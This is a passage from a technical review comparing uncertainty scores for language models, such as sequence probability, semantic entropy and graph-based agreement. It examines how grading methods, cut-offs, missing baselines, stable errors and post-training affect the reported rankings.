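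The paper finds that individual token probabilities are often close to 1 and poorly calibrated, but that their pattern over a whole chain of reasoning is more reliable. Monte Carlo dropout gave better calibration, and rescaling on graded examples could recover useful information from badly calibrated scores. These findings suggest that multiplying token probabilities over a long solution, as the benchmarks above do for their main token-probability score, may understate how useful those probabilities are in mathematics. But all the estimators rely on token probabilities, so the paper gives no direct evidence on whether grouping answers by meaning would work better.

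Tao and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models, far more than any other study discussed here. They compared perplexity with verbalised confidence on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Their results can help a developer choose between reading a model's probabilities and asking for its confidence. The study left out methods that sample several answers, so its results can't show whether either approach is better than semantic entropy.

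### Accuracy against cost

This table compares the work each method requires, assuming ten samples in addition to the answer shown, with its results in LM-Polygraph. Each method has two PRRs, both averaged over the two base models. The first covers the four question-answering datasets, and the second covers the six combinations of translation or summarisation dataset and quality measure.

| Score | Answers generated | Pairs compared by a second model | Question answering | Translation and summarisation |
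|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Sequence entropy | 10–11 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Lexical similarity | 10–11 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Semantic entropy | 10–11 | 9–45 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Degree matrix | 10–11 | 45 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 10–11 | 45, plus one comparison per token | 0.44 | 0.26 |

For question answering, none of the sampling methods improved on sequence probability on average, despite their extra computation. A developer who handles only trivia questions could still gain a little from the degree matrix. With Mistral on TriviaQA, its PRR was 0.67, compared with 0.63 for sequence probability. The model's average quality there was 0.74. If we treat this as the share of right answers, a perfect ordering would raise accuracy by about 19 percentage points, averaged over discard rates from zero to half of the answers. A PRR lead of 0.04 corresponds to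 4% of that gain, or about 0.7 of a point.

The extra computation needed for that gain depends on the length of the output. Ten extra trivia answers total about 43 tokens, which can be fewer than the prompt contains, while ten extra maths solutions total about 1,290. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The second model also adds computation, because the degree matrix compares every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 90 judgements per question. Lexical similarity avoids this step and performed about as well as SAR on question answering.

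The choice is different for summaries, because a score that takes little compute is of little use if its PRR is near zero or negative. Sampling is worth the extra compute there, but comparing meanings may not be, because sequence entropy came within 0.03 of semantic entropy without a second model.

### The pattern and its exceptions

Across these studies, sequence probability does well when the answer is short and the prompt fixes its form, as with option letters and brief factual answers. Scores based on several samples do better when the output can vary more, as with summaries and reasoning written before an answer. Among those scores, pairwise agreement usually predicts errors at least as well as semantic entropy. In Ou and colleagues' tests of direct answers, the degree matrix had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and nearly the same AUROC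 in the other two.

Several results do not fit this pattern. Translations are a sentence or more long, yet sequence probability mostly beat semantic entropy on them when COMET measured quality. The degree matrix did poorly on long maths solutions in LM-Polygraph but very well in the later study. Trivia questions should favour token probabilities, but semantic entropy did much better on the Llama models. If those models did give long answers, what matters is the length of the answer the model writes, which the type of question does not reliably predict.

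A cleaner test would keep the questions and models fixed and change only the length of the answers. Aichberger and colleagues came closest to this by asking for short phrases in one condition and full sentences in the other. Both kinds of score did worse on full sentences, and which of the two was better on them depended on whether the model was instruction-tuned.

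## How grading and the choice of baselines affect the ranking

To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right. They seldom have time to check thousands by hand, so a program compares each answer with a reference answer and labels it right or wrong. The AUROC then measures how well an uncertainty score predicts those labels, including the mistaken ones. Grading mistakes can lower the AUROC of every score, and they can also favour one score over another.

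### Grading by shared words

Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the usual form of the score (F1) is

$$F=\frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

Suppose the reference is "Paris is the capital of France" and the model writes "Paris is not the capital of France". The texts share six words, so the word-overlap score is 12/13, or 0.92. The program marks the answer correct even though it contradicts the reference. Vashurin and colleagues use negation as their example of why word overlap is a poor measure of quality.

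The rule can also mark correct answers as wrong. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words fails, even if it contains the right word.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their grading rule by hand and found that it agreed with a human on 96% of TriviaQA answers and 89% of CoQA answers. This reasonably supports using the rule in their experiment, especially on TriviaQA, where ten worked examples in the prompt encouraged short answers. The same defence doesn't apply to models that reply in full sentences.

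*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) applied the same cut-off to answers from an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Three people graded 200 of the answers, and only 40% of those that ROUGE-L had marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini had marked wrong. Both figures probably understate how well ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini grade in ordinary use, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed.

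### Other ways to grade

Vashurin and colleagues used AlignScore for most of their tasks. This measure comes from a language model trained on inference, paraphrase and fact-checking data. A general-purpose language model can also judge whether an answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 this way and found its grades about 95% accurate when they checked them by hand.

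Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven graders with human judgements of 450 answers, each rated by four people. AlignScore and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed best with the raters, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer but ignores extra words. This version would still accept the negated sentence about Paris, and a model could exploit it by listing several candidate answers.

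A judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the choice of model, or from one run to the next. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, as large as many of the gaps between methods. They recommend averaging the AUROCs computed with several judges. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduces it only slightly further.

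Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer exactly, using unit tests for code or simple rules for constraints on a text's form. Judges can do badly on such tasks. A judge that compares answers with a reference may reject a text that meets the constraints because it has nothing else in common with the reference. Exact checks give the most trustworthy labels available, but a ranking obtained on code may not hold for factual questions.

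### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Grading errors do limited harm if they are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. For a score with a true AUROC of $A$, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\widehat{A}=0.5+(a+b-1)(A-0.5)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.74 and 0.70. Both move towards 0.5 and the gap between them shrinks, but their order stays the same. With a limited number of questions, chance can still reverse the order when the gap is small.

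The ranking is no longer safe when the grader and the score respond to the same irrelevant feature. Length is the clearest case. Suppose a test consists of equal numbers of these four kinds of answer, and the reference is always "Paris":

| Answer | Truth | Words | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Right | 1 | 1.00 | Right |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | Right | 6 | 0.29 | Wrong |
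| "Lyon" | Wrong | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| "The capital of France is Lyon" | Wrong | 6 | 0 | Wrong |

We can now use the number of words as the uncertainty score. Right and wrong answers are equally long here, so length is useless and its true AUROC is 0.5. But the program has labelled the long right answer as wrong, and only "Paris" still counts as right. "Paris" has lower uncertainty than both long answers and ties with "Lyon", so the measured AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83.

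A perfect score would give both right answers an uncertainty of 0 and both wrong answers an uncertainty of 1. It would rank "Paris" below the two wrong answers but tie it with the mislabelled sentence, so its AUROC under this grader's labels would be 0.83, the same as for a count of words.

Sequence probability falls with every extra token, so it partly measures length, and a grader that penalises longer answers makes it look better than it is. Semantic entropy can also be affected, since its standard version uses sequence probabilities. The same grader makes a score look worse than it is if the score tends to be more confident about longer answers.

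A language-model judge could favour meaning-level scores in a similar way. Suppose the judge and the model that groups the samples both treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. The grouping then raises semantic entropy, the judge marks a correct answer wrong, and the test counts this as a detected error. Santilli and colleagues warn about using the same model for grading and for the uncertainty score, though they expect the effect to be limited because judges make fewer mistakes. Their warning makes Verspoor's complaint of circularity more specific. The 2024 study used GPT-4 to grade and GPT-3.5 to group, and related models may make related mistakes.

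### Which rankings changed

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four instruction-tuned models and four question-answering datasets, changing only the grader. They asked the models to answer in full sentences, as the 2024 study did. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed the most. Counting tokens or characters was competitive when the grader relied on word overlap or sentence embeddings, but came last with AlignScore or the Qwen judge. The order of the methods was fairly stable across the three graders that agreed best with people.

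*The Illusion of Progress* gives figures for perplexity and semantic entropy. These are AUROCs for instruction-tuned models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model and dataset | Perplexity, ROUGE-L | Semantic entropy, ROUGE-L | Perplexity, judge | Semantic entropy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, NQ-Open | 0.709 | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1, SQuAD | 0.703 | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.705 |
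| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.832 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.836 | 0.584 | 0.729 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.516 | 0.784 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.726 | 0.627 | 0.707 |

With Mistral on TriviaQA, perplexity led by 0.117 when ROUGE-L supplied the labels and trailed by 0.080 when GPT-4o mini did. The order also changed on NQ-Open. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy was ahead in all six rows. (The paper reports the drop for perplexity on NQ-Open as 45.9%, but it divides by the lower figure. As a share of the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.)

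It is unclear from the table what inflated perplexity's score with Mistral. Perplexity averages over tokens, so the simple length explanation for sequence probability doesn't fit it well. The answer format clearly matters, though. When the prompt included five worked examples, perplexity's average AUROC with the judge's labels was slightly above semantic entropy's on Llama (0.784 against 0.773) and well below it on Mistral (0.645 against 0.732). With ROUGE-L labels, perplexity scored higher than semantic entropy on both models.

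Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by picking a convenient grader. For each method, they counted how often it ranked among the top three on question answering, first with an average over several judges and then with whichever grader suited it best:

| Score | Averaged judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
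| SentSAR | 44% | 56% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Sequence entropy | 0% | 19% |

G-NLL, the negative log-probability of the greedy answer, gained 31 percentage points, and length-normalised semantic entropy gained 10. Changing only the grader could therefore make either method look like the strongest in the table. Averaging the judges gives a fairer test, and length-normalised semantic entropy does better on it. This result carries some weight because three of the four researchers had proposed G-NLL. Outside question answering, they found that simple scores were often competitive and that G-NLL did well on long pieces of code.

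Length reached the top three in 31% of cases even with the averaged judges, which is hard to reconcile with its last place in Santilli and colleagues' tests. Part of the signal may be real, because a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. A biased grader exaggerates this signal, but removing the bias may not eliminate it.

### Where to draw the line between right and wrong

Many graders return a score, and AUROC requires a cut-off to turn it into a label of correct or incorrect. Santilli and colleagues list papers that used 0.5 for ROUGE-L, tried values from 0.1 to 1.0, or used 0.9 for sentence-embedding similarity. The cut-off that agreed best with human raters varied by dataset and by how wordy the answers were.

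*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes AUROC and PRR as "threshold-free". That is true of the uncertainty score, since neither measure needs a level above which the system rejects an answer. But only PRR also works without a cut-off on quality. Suppose four answers have qualities of 1.00, 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and two scores rank them from most to least confident as follows:

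- **Score X:** 0.55, 1.00, 0, 0.45
- **Score Y:** 1.00, 0.45, 0.55, 0

With a cut-off of 0.5, the answers scored 1.00 and 0.55 count as right. X ranks both above the two wrong answers, so its AUROC is 1. Y puts one of the four right-wrong pairs in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.75. But X ranks the 0.55 answer above the 1.00 answer, and the worse of the two wrong answers above the better one. AUROC does not count these mistakes, because each involves two answers with the same label.

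For PRR, drop the least confident answers one at a time. The average quality of the answers that remain starts at 0.50 and becomes 0.52, 0.78 and 0.55 with X, and 0.67, 0.73 and 1.00 with Y. A perfect order gives 0.67, 0.78 and 1.00. Using the mean of each series as the area, as before, gives these results:

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, cut-off 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, cut-off 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
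| AUROC, cut-off 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| PRR | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Moving the cut-off by 0.1 in either direction reverses the ranking. Y's only error is ranking two answers of nearly equal quality in the wrong order. This lowers its PRR slightly, but lowers its AUROC by a quarter when the cut-off falls between the two answers.

Real comparisons are similarly unstable. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) found inconsistent results on TriviaQA as the cut-off changed, with both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Chen, Da and colleagues' *Position* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which the ranking of methods shifts with the cut-off. The 2023 result on TriviaQA is more stable, since semantic entropy kept most of its lead even when exact matching lowered the share of answers counted as right by 11 percentage points.

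When answers are simply right or wrong, a quality score of 0.55 may only mean that the grader is unsure, but PRR treats it as partial credit. Any bias in the quality measure also affects PRR, which is why LM-Polygraph's ranking of methods on translation depended on whether COMET or AlignScore measured quality.

### The missing baseline

A new score can look strong because the researchers left out a competitive baseline. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many studies compare their methods with entropies but omit sequence probability, which is often hard to beat on short outputs. They name the 2023 paper as an example.

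Kuhn and colleagues did test one other score based on the probabilities of particular answers, the gap between the two most probable ones. On CoQA, with a 13-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was only 0.54. They found that the gap was often about the same size whether the two answers shared a meaning or not, so it couldn't separate doubt about wording from doubt about the answer itself. This result doesn't show how well sequence probability would have performed, because the gap discards how probable the leading answer is. Saving compute is also a weak reason to leave out sequence probability, because they generated a separate answer to grade and its probability was available from the same computation.

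Later papers have sometimes cited the experiment for claims it did not test. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that token-level entropy and perplexity perform poorly on free-form answers. However, the experiment's entropy baselines were averages over several sampled answers, and it did not test the perplexity of a single answer.

The objection doesn't affect the 2023 comparison with entropy over strings, but it removes the support for the broader claim that meaning-level scores generally beat token probabilities. Semantic entropy's lead was so small that a slightly better baseline would have overtaken it.

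In LM-Polygraph, which included the same two datasets, sequence probability did rank higher. Length bias probably doesn't explain this result, because the benchmark graded these answers with AlignScore, which Santilli and colleagues found to be independent of length. But when Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged the grades of multiple judges, length-normalised semantic entropy did better than G-NLL, so neither approach is consistently better in the better-graded evidence on question answering.

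## When sampled answers agree but are wrong, or differ but are right

Meaning-level scores use agreement among a model's sampled answers as evidence that the answer is right. These scores are misleading when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, or when its answers differ because the question has several right answers or more than one reading. Both problems can occur even when the program groups the answers by meaning perfectly.

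### Errors that recur in every sample

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples fall in one cluster, whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so stable errors limit how well it can rank answers. Suppose all ten samples agree for a share $w$ of the wrong answers and a share $r$ of the right ones. Even if semantic entropy ranks every other wrong answer above every right one, its AUROC can't exceed

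$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max}=(1-w)+\tfrac12wr$$

With $w=0.4$ and $r=0.8$, the limit is 0.76. The 60% of wrong answers with varied samples are ranked as more uncertain than every right answer. The other 40% tie with the 80% of right answers whose samples agree, and are ranked as less uncertain than the rest.

Such errors occur even when a model knows the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that 10% to 40% of hallucinations of this kind exceed the threshold that best separates certain from uncertain answers. *HACK* (2025) puts the share at 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and which of three measures of certainty it uses. Both ranges exclude errors caused by missing knowledge, so neither gives the share of stable errors among all wrong answers. In both papers, models were still certain more often when they were right than when they hallucinated.

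### The clustering objection

Chen and colleagues argue that stable errors reveal a mistake in the whole approach. Unsupervised clustering sorts data into groups without labels, so it can measure how tightly the groups hold together but not whether they correspond to anything real. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly. The graph-based scores of Lin and colleagues do so implicitly, by linking samples according to similarity and estimating how many groups the links form. On this view, all these scores measure how consistent a model is, not whether it is correct.

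Chen and colleagues also include P(True), because the hidden states behind its high and low values form separate regions in a plot. This is weak evidence, since the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, which makes some separation unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues also compared which questions different scores rank as most uncertain, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the question set QASC. Judging from their overlap figures, only about 24% of the questions in semantic entropy's top tenth were also in the top tenth of a graph-based score. About 15% were in the top tenth for P(True), compared with the 10% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues take this low overlap as evidence that the scores are unreliable. It also counts against their claim that the methods are "philosophically identical", because methods that measured the same thing would agree more often.

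The name "clustering" doesn't show whether a score predicts errors, but researchers can test this by computing the score without labels and then comparing it with graded answers, as was done for the AUROC figures. Chen and colleagues argue in reply that easy cases, in which the model is unsure and its samples scatter, dominate the average. One of the two stricter tests they propose computes AUROC only on the answers with the lowest or highest uncertainty. The result for the lowest-uncertainty answers directly measures how a score handles stable errors.

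The other test counts how many errors a score catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This suits their purpose less well, because a developer has to set the threshold so high that only the most scattered answers exceed it. A score could therefore do well on this test and miss every stable error.

Farquhar and colleagues limited the claim in their 2024 paper to confabulations, so a semantic entropy of zero on an error the model repeats consistently does not contradict it. Chen and colleagues consider a related defence, that uncertainty should measure a model's confidence in an answer rather than whether the answer is true. They reply that an accurate measure of confidence in a false answer does not protect the user. Limiting the claim to confabulations also does not help a developer who wants to catch every kind of error and so needs to know how often consistency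 and correctness go together.

### How often consistency tracks correctness

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements they could test:

- A right answer resembles the other right answers more than a wrong answer does.
- Right answers resemble one another more than wrong answers resemble one another.
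- A right answer resembles the other samples, right or wrong, more than a wrong answer does.

Only the last of these can guide a score in practice, because the others require knowing which samples are right.

Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. For each item, a model produced 30 samples, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The researchers then compared the average word overlap of pairs that include a right answer with that of pairs that include a wrong one. All three statements held on average on all eight datasets. On Natural Questions (NQ), the difference for the last statement was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

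The tendency is less dependable for individual questions. When Xiao and colleagues split Natural Questions into small groups and ran a significance test on each, the groups needed about five questions each for 60% of them to pass. The test also overstates the evidence because it treats pairs of samples as independent, although each sample appears in 29 pairs. The average can also be positive even when a large minority of cases are stable errors.

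They also used similarity to predict errors, scoring each sample by its average similarity to the others:

| AUROC | CoQA | TriviaQA | Spider (SQL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average similarity to other samples | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The result on Spider is the most convincing because a program can run each query and check what it returns. On the other two datasets, the grades and the similarities between answers were both based on word overlap. All three results include answers sampled at temperatures up to 1.5. Users would rarely see the high-temperature answers, which may be easy to recognise as outliers.

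Consistency among sampled answers predicted correctness less well for a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on SQL than for a Code Llama model that received only examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied. The models also differ in origin, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

### Whether token probabilities avoid the problem

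Chen and colleagues leave token entropy and perplexity out of their account of clustering because neither compares samples. But they apply their criticism about stable errors to any method that doesn't check answers against external facts, including methods that use a single answer.

If a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.80, ten samples will all express that meaning only 11% of the time. An error that appears in every sample is therefore usually one to which the model assigns a high probability. If the answer is short enough to have only one natural wording, its sequence probability will be high too.

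When all the samples for a question agree, token probabilities can still help separate right answers from wrong ones if the wrong ones tend to have slightly lower probabilities. This tendency seems weak, since Semantic Energy, which uses the closely related logits, ranked such answers only modestly better than chance.

Probes trained on graded answers avoid the objection because their labels come from outside the model. Chen and colleagues favour this approach, though the probe in the 2024 study did worse on datasets it was not trained on.

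### When a tuned model gives one answer

Stable errors matter more if training makes models give the same answer across samples. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The main experiment sampled ten answers per question from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B at temperature 1 and cut off each answer at 40 tokens.

When Liu grouped answers by the letter pairs they share, all ten answers fell in one cluster on 40% of the 790 questions. Grouping them by sentence embeddings raised this to 79%. On the questions in the 40% group, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500.

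The AUROC of 0.500 follows from the setup, whatever the model does, because every answer in this group has a semantic entropy of zero and so all pairs tie. Liu extends the result to all sampling-based methods, but it applies only to scores that depend only on the clusters. Over all 790 questions, a score based on graded similarity between the samples and the main answer had an AUROC of 0.588, which was not significantly different from token entropy's 0.599. Token entropy was a poor guide, though slightly better than semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.548 with letter pairs and 0.542 with embeddings.

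The share of questions with a single cluster depends heavily on how the program groups the answers:

| Grouping method | Questions | Share with one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 790 | 79.0% |
| Shared letter pairs | 790 | 40.0% |
| Shared letter pairs | First 200 | 28.5% |
| Two-way entailment, three inference models | First 200 | 6.0% to 9.0% |

Semantic entropy normally uses two-way entailment, which found the fewest questions on which all the answers agreed. Liu argues that this test splits answers that agree on the main point but add different details. That is plausible, but the other methods can group answers that disagree, since two sentences can share most of their letter pairs and still contradict each other. Liu also compared two embedding models on 50 questions. They put all the answers in one cluster on 78% and 92% of the questions, but the correlation between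 their cluster counts was only 0.03. Liu takes the high rates as confirmation, but the near-zero correlation means the two models differed on which questions had more varied answers.

The length limit also affects how often sampled answers form a single cluster. In a test on 50 questions that grouped answers by shared letter pairs, the share of questions with only one cluster fell from 32% at a limit of 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. Longer texts tend to overlap less, so part of this fall may come from differences in wording alone.

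### Base and tuned models compared

Liu then compared models at different stages of post-training, using letter pairs and the same 200 questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

| Model | Share with one cluster | Average clusters in ten samples |
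|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| The same after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| The same after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| The same after SFT (Tülu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| The same after SFT, DPO and further reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

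Post-training greatly reduced variety in Qwen3-14B but had much less effect on the other models. The base models' high counts also partly reflect varied wording, because letter pairs don't measure meaning.

Liu identifies DPO as the main cause, but the evidence is thin. In the Mistral series, SFT and DPO each removed about 0.6 clusters, and the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight. In the Llama series, the average number of clusters rose after DPO and reinforcement learning. Qwen, the model with the large effect, has no public version from the intermediate stage.

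The study has one author and tests models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter. Its advice to measure repetition on one's own model and task is sound. But Liu also calls sampling-based scores unreliable once more than 5% of questions give a single cluster. That threshold is too strict, because AUROC can still reach 0.95 if the samples agree for 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

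### The branching factor

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, measured the narrowing from token probabilities instead of clusters. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy over whole outputs, $N$ is their length, and $B$ is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. $B$ was about 12 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.2 for the tuned version. Over ten tokens, a $B$ of 12 gives about 62 billion equally likely strings, and a $B$ of 1.2 gives about six.

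Sampling more randomly restores only some of the variety. When Yang and Holtzman raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding unlikely tokens, accuracy on science and maths questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the tuned one. On 50 of Liu's questions, with five samples each, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster from 62% to 38%.

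The branching factor counts strings, so it can't show how much of the variety lost in tuning was variety in meaning. A tuned model that always opens its replies the same way has a lower branching factor even if its answers are as varied as before.

The result also matters for token-probability scores. Liu attributes token entropy's small advantage to how well it survives post-training, as the Zephyr model kept 66% of its base model's token entropy. In Yang and Holtzman's study, the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2, so entropy per token fell from about 2.5 nats to 0.2, only 7% of its earlier value. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Yang and Holtzman excluded the least likely tokens. Even so, post-training can clearly compress token probabilities as well as reduce the variety of answers. Compression does not by itself spoil a ranking, but it makes the differences between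 the ranked scores smaller.

Yang and Holtzman suggest that tuning mostly steers a model towards predictable paths that the base model already contained. Their evidence is that when they gave base models opening words typical of a tuned model, the branching factor dropped faster than it did after the models' own openings.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A repeated answer is a problem only if it is often wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures a model's confidence as the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning, then checks how often that meaning is correct. The experiments use models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems, with 50 samples per question.

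Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four datasets, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. When a calibrated model expresses the same meaning in nearly all its samples for a question, that meaning is nearly always right. But many tuned models were overconfident.

Pre-training and later reward-based training can favour different distributions of answers. Suppose a model's evidence supports answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. The pre-training loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers in those proportions. If later training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, answering in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while always answering A earns 0.60. The reward therefore favours unanimous answers even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

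A comparison of three models built on Mistral 7B fits this account. The version trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, were better calibrated. Liu found that a similar DPO model's sampled answers formed a single cluster on only 4% of questions, so a model can become overconfident without giving identical answers.

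Rescaling confidence scores can often correct overconfidence, but it can't separate questions that have the same score. It therefore doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones once post-training has made the model's sampled answers agree equally often in both cases.

Written reasoning also affected calibration on maths, sometimes in the opposite direction. When base models reasoned step by step on school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. The proposed explanation is that calibration over meanings requires a model to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, which it can't do if it needs to work through the problem first. Semantic entropy can then be high even though the most common answer is right.

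### Questions with more than one right answer

Samples can also differ because the question has more than one correct answer. A model asked to name a river in France might answer "the Seine", "the Loire" and "the Rhône" equally often. Semantic entropy is then 1.10 nats, the same as if the model were guessing among three birthplaces for Marie Curie.

An ambiguous question can have the same effect. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) uses the example of the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. The paper separates uncertainty caused by the question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, by having the model answer several clarified versions. If $r$ is a reading of the question and $I$ is the mutual information between reading and answer, the entropy over meanings splits into two parts:

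$$H(c\mid x)=I(c;r\mid x)+\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,H(c\mid x,r)$$

The sum is the average uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. Suppose the United States and Japan are equally likely readings, and the model is sure of a different answer for each. The total is 0.69 nats, all from the ambiguity. The total is the same if the question names the country and the model is split evenly between two numbers, but then all of it comes from missing knowledge. Semantic entropy gives only the total, so it can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

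Ambiguous questions are common in the datasets researchers use to compare uncertainty scores. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), more than half of the natural queries in AmbigQA, which extends Natural Questions, are ambiguous, as are about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA. The effect of ambiguity on AUROC depends on the grading. If the grader accepts every valid reading, high entropy on these questions is a false alarm. If the reference covers only one reading, the grader marks some valid answers wrong, and high semantic entropy on those answers counts as correctly predicting an error.

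*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that questions with several right answers and ambiguous questions affect uncertainty scores in opposite ways. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, right answers to questions with several possible answers had higher uncertainty, and their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. On ambiguous questions, the model tended to settle on one reading and repeat it, so uncertainty was lower than on questions it answered wrongly. Token-probability scores were also low, partly because models gave generic answers that fit several readings. Combined methods had the same weaknesses.

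If a model's answer to an ambiguous question is right under a sensible reading, a low uncertainty score predicts its correctness well. The low score is a fault only if the developer also wants the system to notice that the question is unclear and ask what the user meant.

Testing these effects requires questions whose valid answers are all known. *MAQA* (2024) is a benchmark of such questions, each with several unambiguous answers. Most of the answers are short, because long answers are harder to check for correctness.

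### Using the logic between different answers

Some answers differ only because one is more specific than another. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that accounts for this. The method groups answers by two-way entailment, as semantic entropy does, but also keeps the one-way entailments and contradictions that semantic entropy discards.

The program first finds the most specific answers, meaning those that no other answer entails. Each of them receives its own probability plus that of every vaguer answer it entails. The program rescales these totals to sum to 1 and computes their entropy, $H_{\text{imp}}$. It then raises the result according to $D$, the share of pairs among the most specific answers that contradict each other:

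$$\mathrm{LGU}=(1+D)\,H_{\text{imp}}$$

Suppose ten samples about Marie Curie's birthplace give "Warsaw" six times, "Poland" three times and "Paris" once. These answers form three clusters, so semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. In the new score, the share for "Poland" is added to the share for "Warsaw" because "Warsaw" entails "Poland". The totals are then 0.9 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.33. "Warsaw" and "Paris" contradict each other, so $D$ is 1 and the final score is 0.65. If none of the answers were "Paris", the final score would be zero.

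Dong and colleagues tested the score on four question-answering datasets with eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It had the best average rank for AUROC, accuracy after rejecting uncertain answers, and calibration error. Its largest gains over semantic entropy were 7.1% in AUROC and 3.5% in the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Both were on questions whose sampled answers were logically related, the kind the method was designed for, so a typical gain will be smaller.

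The method depends on the inference model's judgements being logically consistent. In a large check, its entailment judgements were transitive in 97.0% of cases, and its contradiction judgements were symmetric in 92.8%.

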